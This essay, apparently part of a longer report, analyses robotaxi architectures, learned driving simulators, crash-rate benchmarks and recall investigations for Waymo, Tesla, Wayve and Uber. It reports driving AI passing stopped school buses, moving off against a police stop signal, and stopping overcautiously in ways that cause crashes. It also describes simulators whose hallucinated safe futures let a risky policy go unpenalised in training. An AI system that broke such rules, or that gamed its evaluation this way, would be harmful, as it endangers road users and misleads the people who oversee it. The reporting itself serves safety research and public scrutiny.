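Waymo no longer fits the traditional modular design. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the old collection of specialised modules as unmaintainable at scale, and *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes its replacement. One network combines camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects and a set of embeddings, which are learned strings of numbers without meanings assigned by engineers. A second network, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes. For example, it can prompt the car to turn round if a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane. It is too slow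 to control the car, so it only supplies hints. A third network, the World Decoder, uses all this to forecast what other road users will do and to propose a path.

Waymo's cars have an explicit world model produced by learned networks. The decoder also receives the embeddings, so information about a cyclist's wave could reach it even if the object list has no way to represent the gesture. Outsiders can't tell how much the proposed path depends on the objects and how much on the embeddings. It could depend entirely on the embeddings, with the object list used only for checking.

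A separate validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that violate them. Thirumalai told Axios that even the largest AI models still hallucinate, and that a car can't reload and try again. Waymo calls the layer independent, but also says that explicit objects help make validation possible, and those objects come from the first network. Waymo doesn't say whether the layer has another source of information. If it doesn't, it will miss any cyclist the first network misses.

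Tesla is much closer to the end-to-end extreme. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) explains that the driving network no longer performs explicit perception of vehicles or road boundaries. One of his main arguments is that engineers can't write down what people want from a driver. When a deep puddle fills the lane and the oncoming lane is visibly empty, most people would drive round the puddle. A hand-written planner needs one cost for the puddle and another for the oncoming lane, and the right costs vary from street to street. A network can learn the balance from examples. This is a good argument against hand-written costs but not against world models, because a world model doesn't set the costs, just as RaWMPC's world model doesn't set its weights.

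Tesla's network can also output objects, traffic lights, a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene or an explanation in words. Elluswamy says these outputs help engineers find faults and give some guarantee of safety. They can support a guarantee only if the steering depends on the same information, and TransFuser++'s failures in the Fail2Drive tests show that the steering may not depend on it.

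Elluswamy's best evidence for something like a world model is a video in which a car ahead of a Tesla spins out of control. The Tesla starts braking while the other car is still sliding out of the Tesla's path, before that car hits a barrier and bounces back. Elluswamy takes this to mean that the network models second-order effects. That's possible, but Tesla also searches its fleet's recordings for rare events to train on, and a network that had only learned to brake when a car ahead turns sideways would also brake early. Engineers could test this by removing the barrier in simulation. If the network predicts the rebound, the Tesla should brake less when the barrier is gone.

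Each Tesla has two computers that run copies of the network and check each other. This protects against a broken computer, but not against a mistake that both copies have learned, because their outputs will match.

Wayve also uses an end-to-end network, which it says doesn't depend on detailed maps or hand-coded rules (The Free Press Journal, *Wayve, Uber Launch London's 1st Self-Driving Taxis With Human Safety Drivers*, 2026). The reasons for this approach are partly commercial. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Sequoia Capital that Wayve wants to supply many manufacturers without building a separate network for each application. Wayve's London service began on 3 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* reports that the safety driver briefly took over at a junction near Big Ben during a demonstration two days earlier.

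### What the map supplies

Waymo uses high-definition maps, which record details of the road that ordinary navigation maps leave out. Waymo calls them a "prior", a term from statistics for what one believes before seeing new evidence. Suppose the map shows a stop sign at a junction and there is a 99 percent chance that it is still there. The car's camera doesn't detect one. If $m$ is the chance that the camera misses a sign that is there, and it never reports one that isn't, then

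$$P(\text{sign is there} \mid \text{none detected}) = \frac{0.99\,m}{0.99\,m + 0.01}$$

When a lorry hides the spot, $m$ might be 0.95 and the probability stays at about 99 percent, but with a clear view, $m$ might be 0.005 and the probability falls to 33 percent. The map therefore matters most when the car can't see well, and sensor data can outweigh it when the view is good. Waymo hasn't published how its networks weight map and sensor data.

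A map makes forecasting easier because most vehicles follow lanes, though the map itself contains no forecasts. It also helps a car keep track of its position, which the taxi network did poorly despite its good internal map. Waymo says its maps also free computing power for handling new things on the road, such as a temporary stop sign.

Elluswamy lists maps and navigation among the inputs to Tesla's network, although people often describe the system as driving without maps. Teslarati calls these maps navigation maps. The companies therefore disagree more about how much detail a car needs in advance than about whether it should have a map.

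### What remote staff supply

A robotaxi behind a stopped van may not be able to tell whether the van has parked or is waiting in a queue. If the van is in a queue, pulling out to pass it would be wrong. Robotaxi companies employ remote staff to answer questions like this. A person who looks at the video might notice the van's driver unloading parcels.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what these staff do. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, allows its staff only to give advice. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) adds that if nobody responds, the truck should still be able to reach safety, for example by pulling off the motorway. Waymo's reply also describes its staff as advisers. The car sends a question and keeps control while it waits, and it usually resolves the problem before anyone answers. Staff can suggest a path round an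 obstacle, but the car can reject it.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote staff were on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The median one-way delay between car and staff was 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A car at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, before the person has begun to react. Remote staff can help a car interpret a confusing scene, but they are too slow to prevent an imminent collision, and Waymo doesn't use them for that.

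Tesla gives its remote staff more control. It told Markey in a letter that they can change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it remotely. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can't drive it faster than 10 mph. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese companies Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide also use remote operators who can drive the cars.

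All seven companies told Senator Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but his office says a federal investigation casts doubt on this.

Remote help makes it harder to judge the software in a fleet's cars from the fleet's record. When a car requests help with a delivery van, it relies on a person's understanding of what delivery drivers do. Waymo treats the share of requests in which human input changes the car's plan as a trade secret, so outsiders can't work out how well its cars would drive without help.

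### Simulators that the industry calls world models

Driving companies often use "world model" to mean a learned simulator, but Waymo also uses the term for the large network behind its driving software. That network is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller networks to imitate it. The product named the Waymo World Model is a simulator that generates scenes for training and testing but doesn't drive the car.

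Elluswamy explains how Tesla can train a driving policy and a simulator on the same recordings. If $s_t$ is what the cameras record at one moment and $a_t$ is what the driver does, the policy learns to predict the action, while the simulator learns to predict what the cameras will record next:

$$\text{policy: } s_t \rightarrow a_t \qquad\qquad \text{simulator: } (s_t, a_t) \rightarrow s_{t+1}$$

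Engineers then connect the policy and the simulator in a loop. The policy chooses an action, the simulator generates the next images for eight cameras, and the policy responds to those. Tesla uses the loop to replay old failures with new software. In one case, a car had passed too close to a person walking a dog at night, and the newer software left more room. Engineers can also make a vehicle in the recording cut in front of the car, or use the loop for reinforcement learning.

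A car can run a driving policy that was trained in a simulator without running the simulator itself. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained one policy in a learned simulator and another in a simulator that reprojects recorded images, then tested both in a real driver-assistance system. This fits the claim that reliable AI systems need a world model, if the claim means that developers need one for training.

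Google DeepMind trained Genie 3 on a huge and varied collection of videos, and Waymo then adapted it for its simulator. Waymo (2026) explains in *The Waymo World Model* that further training taught the model to produce lidar data as well as images. Engineers can control the car's actions, the layout of the scene and the other road users, or use text prompts to add things such as fog or an elephant. They can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

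One use is to ask what would have happened if the car had acted differently, for example whether it could safely have gone ahead when it gave way. Older methods reconstruct a scene from recorded images and break down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route. Waymo's simulator generates the missing parts, which makes the video look better but means that part of the answer is invented. If the car had pulled out from behind the van, the cyclist might have braked or swerved, and no recording shows which. The simulator has to predict a response, and whether the manoeuvre is judged safe depends on that prediction. For scenes with elephants, Waymo has little or no fleet data to check the prediction against.

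*GAIA-2* (2025) describes a similar simulator from Wayve, which generates matching videos for several cameras in British, American and German settings. Engineers can describe a scene to it directly or feed in embeddings from a driving model. The second option suggests that the driving model's embeddings contain much information about a scene but, like a probe result, doesn't show that the model uses that information to drive. GAIA-2's successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2, and trained on roughly ten times as much data, according to EVMagz. Wayve built GAIA-3 mainly to evaluate end-to-end driving systems, because real hazards are rare and unsafe to reproduce, as James (2025) reports in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*.

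### Simulators that make bad driving look safe

Recordings of human drivers contain few dangerous actions, so RaWMPC practises them in a simulator. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) reports that simulators trained only on such recordings hallucinate when given a dangerous action, and tend to generate a safe future that doesn't match it. Vista, an earlier simulator, failed to follow a command to steer off the road.

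This is worse than random error. If a policy swerves towards the kerb but the simulator shows the car continuing along its lane, the policy passes the test. During reinforcement learning, it gets no penalty for the swerve.

To fix this, the researchers added crashes and other bad driving from CARLA, where they do no damage. They collected 88,000 short clips, some from a competent driving policy and others from a car that picked its steering and speed at random. They combined these with about 4 million clips of real driving, so the CARLA clips made up only 2 percent of the total. They couldn't train on CARLA alone, because its graphics look too different from real roads.

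They also changed the training method. ReSim is a diffusion model, which learns to recover video from noise. When a training clip contains little noise, the network can average neighbouring frames without learning how things move. The researchers therefore raised the share of heavily noised clips from a half to two-thirds. They also penalised errors in how the video changes between frames.

The test compared the path implied by each generated video with the path the car should have taken, using 540 samples from a Waymo dataset that was not part of ReSim's training data. Lower scores are better, and even real video scores 0.58.

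| Simulator | No action supplied | Human driver's action supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 5.68 | 1.89 |
| ReSim, without CARLA clips | 1.47 | 1.18 |
| ReSim | 1.13 | 0.86 |

When the simulators received the human driver's action, ReSim improved on Vista by 1.03. The CARLA clips accounted for 0.32 of that, and other differences between the systems accounted for the rest.

These scores cover only ordinary human driving. For dangerous actions, there is no recording of what would have happened, so Yang, Chitta and colleagues asked people to compare videos from different simulators. ReSim received the most votes both for realism and for following the commanded path. This is good evidence that ReSim follows dangerous commands better than the other simulators, but weaker evidence that it predicts the consequences correctly, because a viewer can't judge whether a real car would have stopped half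 a metre short of the crash. Much of what ReSim has learned about crashes also comes from another simulator, CARLA, including any errors in CARLA's physics.

The companies' own simulators may have less of this problem. Tesla's fleet records real crashes, and Elluswamy says that any kind of driving is good enough for training the simulator. Genie 3's training data included far more than careful driving. But crashes are rare in any fleet's recordings, and more video alone doesn't ensure that a simulator responds correctly to a dangerous command.

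### Whether any driverless service relies on patterns alone

A fleet that drove safely without human help using only pattern matching would refute the claim that reliable driving requires a world model inside the system. Waymo's fleet can't provide that test because its cars forecast what other road users will do. Wayve's London cars can't either, because they still have safety drivers.

Tesla comes closest to driving without an explicit world model. Its driverless cars run on an end-to-end network, and nothing Elluswamy describes requires the network to forecast anything before it steers. But the network is also trained to output objects and three-dimensional scenes, which may lead it to represent them when it drives. Tesla also tests its policies in a learned world model and can train them there. Nobody outside the company has published experiments on this network like the edits that revealed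 the taxi network's map, so there are no good grounds for saying either that it is a pure pattern matcher or that it contains a world model.

Comparing Waymo's crash record with Tesla's wouldn't settle the question either, because the fleets also differ in their sensors, maps, remote staff and streets. Tesla or Wayve could run a controlled comparison by training two otherwise identical networks, one with the extra outputs and simulator practice and one without, and testing both on real roads with safety drivers.

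## Crash statistics from driverless fleets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, with no human driver or safety operator in the car. On its Safety Impact website, Waymo compares the fleet's crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison covers surface streets in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and counts crashes no matter who caused them.

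| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The first row depends on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicts, a reduction of 95 percent, which implies that the benchmark predicts about 58 and Waymo had three. Luck is still unlikely to explain a gap this large. A fleet that averaged nine such crashes over this distance, already 84 percent below 58, would have three or fewer only about 2 percent of the time. It is harder to establish whether 58 is the right number to compare with.

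### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, applied it to the first 56.7 million miles. It has four steps:

1. From state records of police-reported crashes, count the passenger vehicles that crashed in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
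2. Divide by the number of miles that people drove on the same kinds of road.
3. Give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most.
4. For the any-injury rate only, add an estimate of the crashes that nobody reported to the police.

The first step counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because Waymo's own figures do the same. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so a benchmark that counted crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

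The third step can change the benchmark greatly. Suppose human drivers crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles downtown, for an average of three crashes per million miles. The benchmark for a robotaxi fleet that drives three-quarters of its miles downtown should be five.

The fourth step corrects the human crash rate for underreporting, using an estimate by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. If Waymo's researchers divided by 0.68, the uncorrected human rate was about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 74 percent below even the uncorrected rate, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the correction. The researchers don't correct the human rates for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries, though Waymo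 thinks these crashes, too, probably go unreported more often for human drivers than for its own cars.

Crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage records are annual averages, so the benchmark can't account for the hours when robotaxis operate. Waymo has also driven too few freeway miles for a comparison on freeways.

### Results by type of crash

The next table shows crashes in which someone reported an injury.

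| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash, after an earlier one | 55 | 23 | −59% |
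| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's crashes, and in most of them the Waymo is in front. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines reports on 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of these crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo had stopped at a sign or a light.

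Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this imbalance for all the US companies that report automated-vehicle crashes. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so human drivers as a group must strike others as often as they are struck. In the more severe crashes, automated vehicles struck another vehicle about one-eighth as often as they were struck. Without Waymo the ratio was similar, but there were so few crashes that the true ratio could be anywhere from zero to almost one-half.

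A ratio like this would also look good if automated cars braked so abruptly that other drivers kept hitting them from behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study of Waymo's crash rates, makes that less likely. It found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40 percent less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars, though with only 13 such crashes, the data don't quite rule out the possibility of no difference. Waymos rear-ended the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did.

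### Independent checks and objections

Teoh and colleagues did their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, whereas people often don't report real crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the reports on 736 crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent. Of these, 64 crashes occurred in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate of 1.28 per million, which is 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo says in Streetsblog's *Report: Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) that the study confirms its own peer-reviewed analyses.

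The two analyses differ on San Francisco. Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes there, its largest. Teoh and colleagues found only a 35 percent reduction in crashes of all severities, compared with 76 percent in Phoenix. Streetsblog suggests that the San Francisco result may come from inconsistent judgements about which crashes people would report.

The choice of benchmark also affects the estimated reduction. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues' figures for San Francisco imply a reduction of 76 percent, based on five Waymo crashes. Their human rate is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of this gap. Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the streets its cars use. Waymo's choice suits the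 question better, but it makes the size of the reduction depend heavily on a statistical adjustment by Waymo's own staff. Waymo publishes the data that others would need to check this adjustment.

Another objection is that driverless cars often crash with nobody inside, so fewer people can get hurt. About half of the Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes were empty. Jang found that 66 percent of human drivers' crashes injured someone, compared with 28 percent of all driverless crashes and 44 percent of driverless crashes with passengers on board. Jang's figures imply that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap in severity. Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes that caused injuries, which is good evidence that empty seats explain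 only a small part of the overall reduction.

The average human driver may also be too weak a benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues write that beating it doesn't make a fleet "safe". Waymo answers that it is measuring its effect on roads as they are now. It also cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers of recent car models, who make fewer claims than average. Nobody has reliable mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco as its benchmark, but it covered only about a million driverless Waymo miles.

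The rules for counting crashes also leave out some of the harm a robotaxi can cause. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it wasn't equipped to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. According to Understanding AI, an SUV swung around the Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's rules exclude this crash because nothing touched the Waymo and because it happened on a freeway. Police records also leave out human drivers whose cars weren't in the collision, so excluding crashes without contact is fair to both. But Understanding AI found that when Waymos did make mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious, and a car that stops where no person would can cause crashes between other vehicles.

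### How many miles would show that a fleet kills no more people

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a very large fleet needs years to measure them. If a fleet has fatal crashes at an average rate of $r$ per mile, the chance that it drives $n$ miles without one is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-rn}$$

If a fleet's true rate is $r$ fatal crashes per mile, its chance of driving $n$ miles without one falls to 5 percent when $rn$ is about 3. If a fleet has driven $n$ miles without a fatal crash, we can therefore be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

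NHTSA estimated that about 1.2 people died per 100 million miles on US roads in 2024. To show a rate no worse than that, a fleet would need

$$n = \frac{3}{1.2 \times 10^{-8}} = 250 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made the same calculation for the research organisation RAND in *Driving to Safety* (2016). With the lower rate of the time, 1.09, they got 275 million miles, which would have taken a test fleet of 100 cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night. Waymo has now passed the 250 million.

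But the national figure is a poor match because it counts deaths, includes freeways and covers the whole country. Teoh and colleagues recorded 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, so a fleet with no fatal crashes would need only 136 million miles to show that it was no worse than human drivers.

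Waymo's fleet has had fatal crashes, however, and each one raises the distance it needs.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to match 1.2 per 100 million | Miles needed to match 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 395 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 525 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 646 million | 352 million |

Waymo doesn't publish a count of fatal crashes, but it lists only three crashes in its category of serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal unless a police report is missing. Press reports describe two fatal crashes in 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and was then hit by another car. If those are the only two, Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall just short of the 286 million it would need on the closer benchmark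 and far short of the 525 million it would need on the national one.

The closer benchmark may also make Waymo look safer than it is, because nearly half of the Waymo crashes in Teoh and colleagues' data happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes. People are less likely to die in a crash on a slow road. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

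Measuring how safe a fleet is also takes far more miles than showing that it is no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the fatality rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. Waymo (2026) says it now drives more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million a week, 8.8 billion miles would take about 42 years.

All of these calculations assume that the fleet's driving software stays the same. Waymo's figures combine every software release since the service began, though about four-fifths of the miles date from 2025 or later. If each release were evaluated separately, Waymo would need about 34 weeks without a fatal crash to reach 136 million miles, and by then it would probably have changed the software again. Waymo defends combining releases by saying that safety researchers do the same for technologies such as automatic emergency braking, and that it assesses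 each release before using it. Combining releases is reasonable for estimating how many injuries the fleet has prevented so far, but the combined figures are much weaker evidence that the next release will be safe.

Problems would show up sooner in injury crashes. At 4 million miles a week, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes a week and Waymo about three. If a new software release had injury crashes as often as the average human driver, the increase would be clear within a week or two. If it doubled Waymo's own rate, detecting the change might take a month.

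### Tesla's figures

Tesla publishes a crash rate for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver-assistance system in its customers' cars. In November 2025, its safety page listed about 5.1 million miles per major collision in North America, compared with about 700,000 for the average US driver. Expressed per million miles, as Waymo's rates are, that is 0.20 major collisions compared with 1.4.

These figures describe a person and a computer driving together, so Tesla's 5 million miles per collision is consistent with very different crash rates for the software alone. If the person prevents 99 of every 100 crashes that the software would cause, the software alone would crash every 50,000 miles. If the person prevents nine in ten, it would crash every 500,000. Drivers can also switch the system off when conditions look difficult, so the record leaves out some of the hardest miles. But supervision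 can fail. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that monitoring such a system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much.

Tesla also defines crashes differently, counting a collision as major if an airbag or similar restraint deploys in the Tesla. Waymo's main airbag figure includes the other vehicles in a crash, and a car that runs into the back of a Waymo may set off its own airbags but not the Waymo's. Waymo's rate is 0.29 per million miles counting airbags in any vehicle and 0.05 counting only those in the Waymo. The second definition is closer to Tesla's, but Tesla's figure also includes freeway driving, and Tesla compares fairly new cars with a national average that includes much older ones.

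Tesla's driverless service would be a better comparison, but nobody can calculate its crash rate. Companies have to report crashes to NHTSA but not mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles. If Tesla published its mileage, a basic test wouldn't take long. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 2.32 airbag crashes per million miles, so by the rule of three, about 1.3 million driverless miles there without an airbag crash would be enough to show that Tesla's cars have a lower rate of these crashes than human drivers.

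### Reliability without an explanation

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its service is reliable on the surface streets of five urban areas, where reliable means having few injury crashes. It also refutes any general claim that systems built largely from learned networks can't be reliable in traffic. But we can't tell from it whether the cars need their explicit forecasts of what other road users will do.

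The results by crash type don't show whether the safety gains come from prediction. Waymo prevents the most injuries at intersections, where driving seems to demand prediction, but a car that never runs a red light, never speeds and can see in all directions would avoid many of those crashes without forecasting anything. Single-vehicle crashes fell by just as much, and sobriety and moderate speed could explain most of that improvement.

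Waymo's expansion into new cities provides some evidence about robustness. In Atlanta, which Waymo added to its analysis in 2026, injury crashes were 87 percent below the benchmark over 8.6 million miles. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher quoted by Waymo, says that the consistency across cities strengthens the conclusions. But Waymo chose these cities and prepared its cars for them. Analysts cited by Quartz object that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. None of the five areas gets much snow. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to the places where Waymo goes next.

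Waymo argues that its crash rates couldn't be so low if its cars failed in the challenging situations that people face over a lifetime of driving. This is convincing for hazards that a large fleet meets every week, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but much less so for rare ones. Suppose that one mile in a thousand involves some unusual condition in which the cars are 20 times as likely as usual to injure someone. Over the whole record, injury crashes would rise from about 183 to 186 or 187, and chance alone often changes a total of that size by a dozen. Someone would have to examine the crashes individually to find out that the condition was dangerous.

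## Failures recorded in recalls and investigations

Unlike a fleet's crash rate, recall filings and accident investigations sometimes show what went wrong in the cars that crashed, because they describe what a car detected and what it did next.

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and provide a remedy. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update, which the cars may already have by the time the company files its report. NHTSA also opens its own investigations, which begin with a preliminary evaluation and can move on to a more detailed engineering analysis. It can open a recall query when it doubts that a remedy has worked. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't order a recall.

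To explain a failure, it helps to ask exactly what the car would have had to represent to avoid it, and whether something simpler, such as a fixed rule or a better sensor, would also have prevented it. This is more useful than saying that the car "didn't understand" its situation, which can be said of almost any failure.

### The pedestrian whose track kept restarting

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver at the wheel. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. In its 2019 report on the crash, the NTSB described how the software then classified her and what path it predicted for her.

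| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Other object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It predicted that an object it couldn't classify would stay where it was. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Yet two of her positions, a second apart, would have shown that she was walking towards the car's lane. At a normal pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers nearly eight metres in 5.6 seconds, which is more than two lanes.

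When the software finally placed her in the car's path, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing needless hard braking. The car was then about 23 metres from her, travelling at 43 mph, and would have needed about 26 metres to stop if it slowed at 7 metres per second squared. It hit her at 39 mph. Immediate braking would have cut the impact speed to about 15 mph, ignoring the time that brakes take to respond.

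A better world model would probably have prevented this death. Uber's car already had an explicit model, with objects, classes and predicted paths, but it lacked continuity from one moment to the next. But the NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver looking at her phone instead of the road. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its oversight of safety drivers. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

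### The officer behind the traffic

A Waymo collision on 8 May 2026 also involved something that dropped out of view. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* summarises the company's account from recall filing 26E087. At an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand, an officer signalled the Waymo to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the Waymo moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

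To act correctly, the car had to represent the officer and the order to stop, which still applied, even though it could see neither at that moment. TecnoAndroid concludes that the system kept no memory of the gesture. That fits the facts, but the software may instead have stored the order and then overridden it because the intersection was clear.

A simple memory would have prevented the collision. After a signal to stop, the car could wait until someone signals it to go, which requires no forecast. But a car with only this rule would wait indefinitely if the officer left, so it would also need a way to judge whether the officer was still in charge.

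Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) probably describes the same collision, although the public copy leaves out the day. The crash happened in May at an Austin intersection where police were directing traffic. The other car had entered on an officer's instruction, and the Waymo slowed to yield before they touched. The Waymo's speed was 8 mph, and nobody reported an injury, but both cars needed towing. Waymo wrote that its car had stopped and then proceeded "after cross traffic cleared", but didn't mention that an officer had told it to stop or that it had lost sight of the officer. If this is the same collision, readers couldn't have learned from the crash report the cause that Waymo gave six months later.

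Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Making way for a school bus

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Starting in September 2025, some of Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for these buses but then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, traces the fault to two parts of the software.

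One was an older feature that makes the car get out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The other was a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. With the new method, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove off to make way.

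These cars detected the bus and responded to it, but their software then made two mistakes. It made a poor prediction, because a bus with its stop arm out normally stays where it is. It also put making way for the bus ahead of staying stopped, although even a driver who is in the way must wait. Correcting either mistake would have prevented this failure. Waymo changed the priorities, so staying stopped for the bus now comes before making way. A rule never to move while the stop arm is out would also work and requires no prediction.

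A change to the car's predictions triggered the failure, which fits poorly with the expectation that world models make cars reliable. The car already had the bad priority, but it caused this behaviour only after the predictions changed. However, keeping predictions separate from priorities probably helped Waymo find the fault. The first known event happened on 22 September, and engineers identified the mechanism in October.

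Explicit predictions are also useful to investigators. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for video showing the car's planned paths alongside the paths it had predicted for other road users. The developer of an end-to-end network might have nothing equivalent to provide, or only optional outputs that may not affect the steering.

The incident that prompted this investigation may have had another cause. NHTSA describes a Waymo that stopped beside a school bus, then steered around the front of it, close to students who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. Waymo doesn't discuss that incident in its recall filing, where it attributes 12 traffic citations to the fault and states that the fault caused no collisions.

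Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after the fix, and notes that the total isn't public. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

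We can't tell from the word "majority" whether the fix reduced the rate of violations. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the installation, and about fifty more passed before the query. If there were 12 incidents in the first period and 15 in the second, most would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen by 80 percent. The fleet also roughly doubled its weekly mileage, so the rate per mile would have fallen further. But drivers aren't supposed to pass any stopped school buses, so the cars would still have a problem even at a much lower rate.

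Some of the later incidents may be unrelated to the car's predictions. The NTSB is still investigating one in Austin on 12 January 2026, along with similar ones there. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises*, an aggregated news report, describes an incident that month in which a Waymo stopped behind a school bus, then drove on after a remote agent mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. Other drivers had also failed to stop. If this account is right, the car had requested help and drove on because of the agent's error.

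### Water of unknown depth

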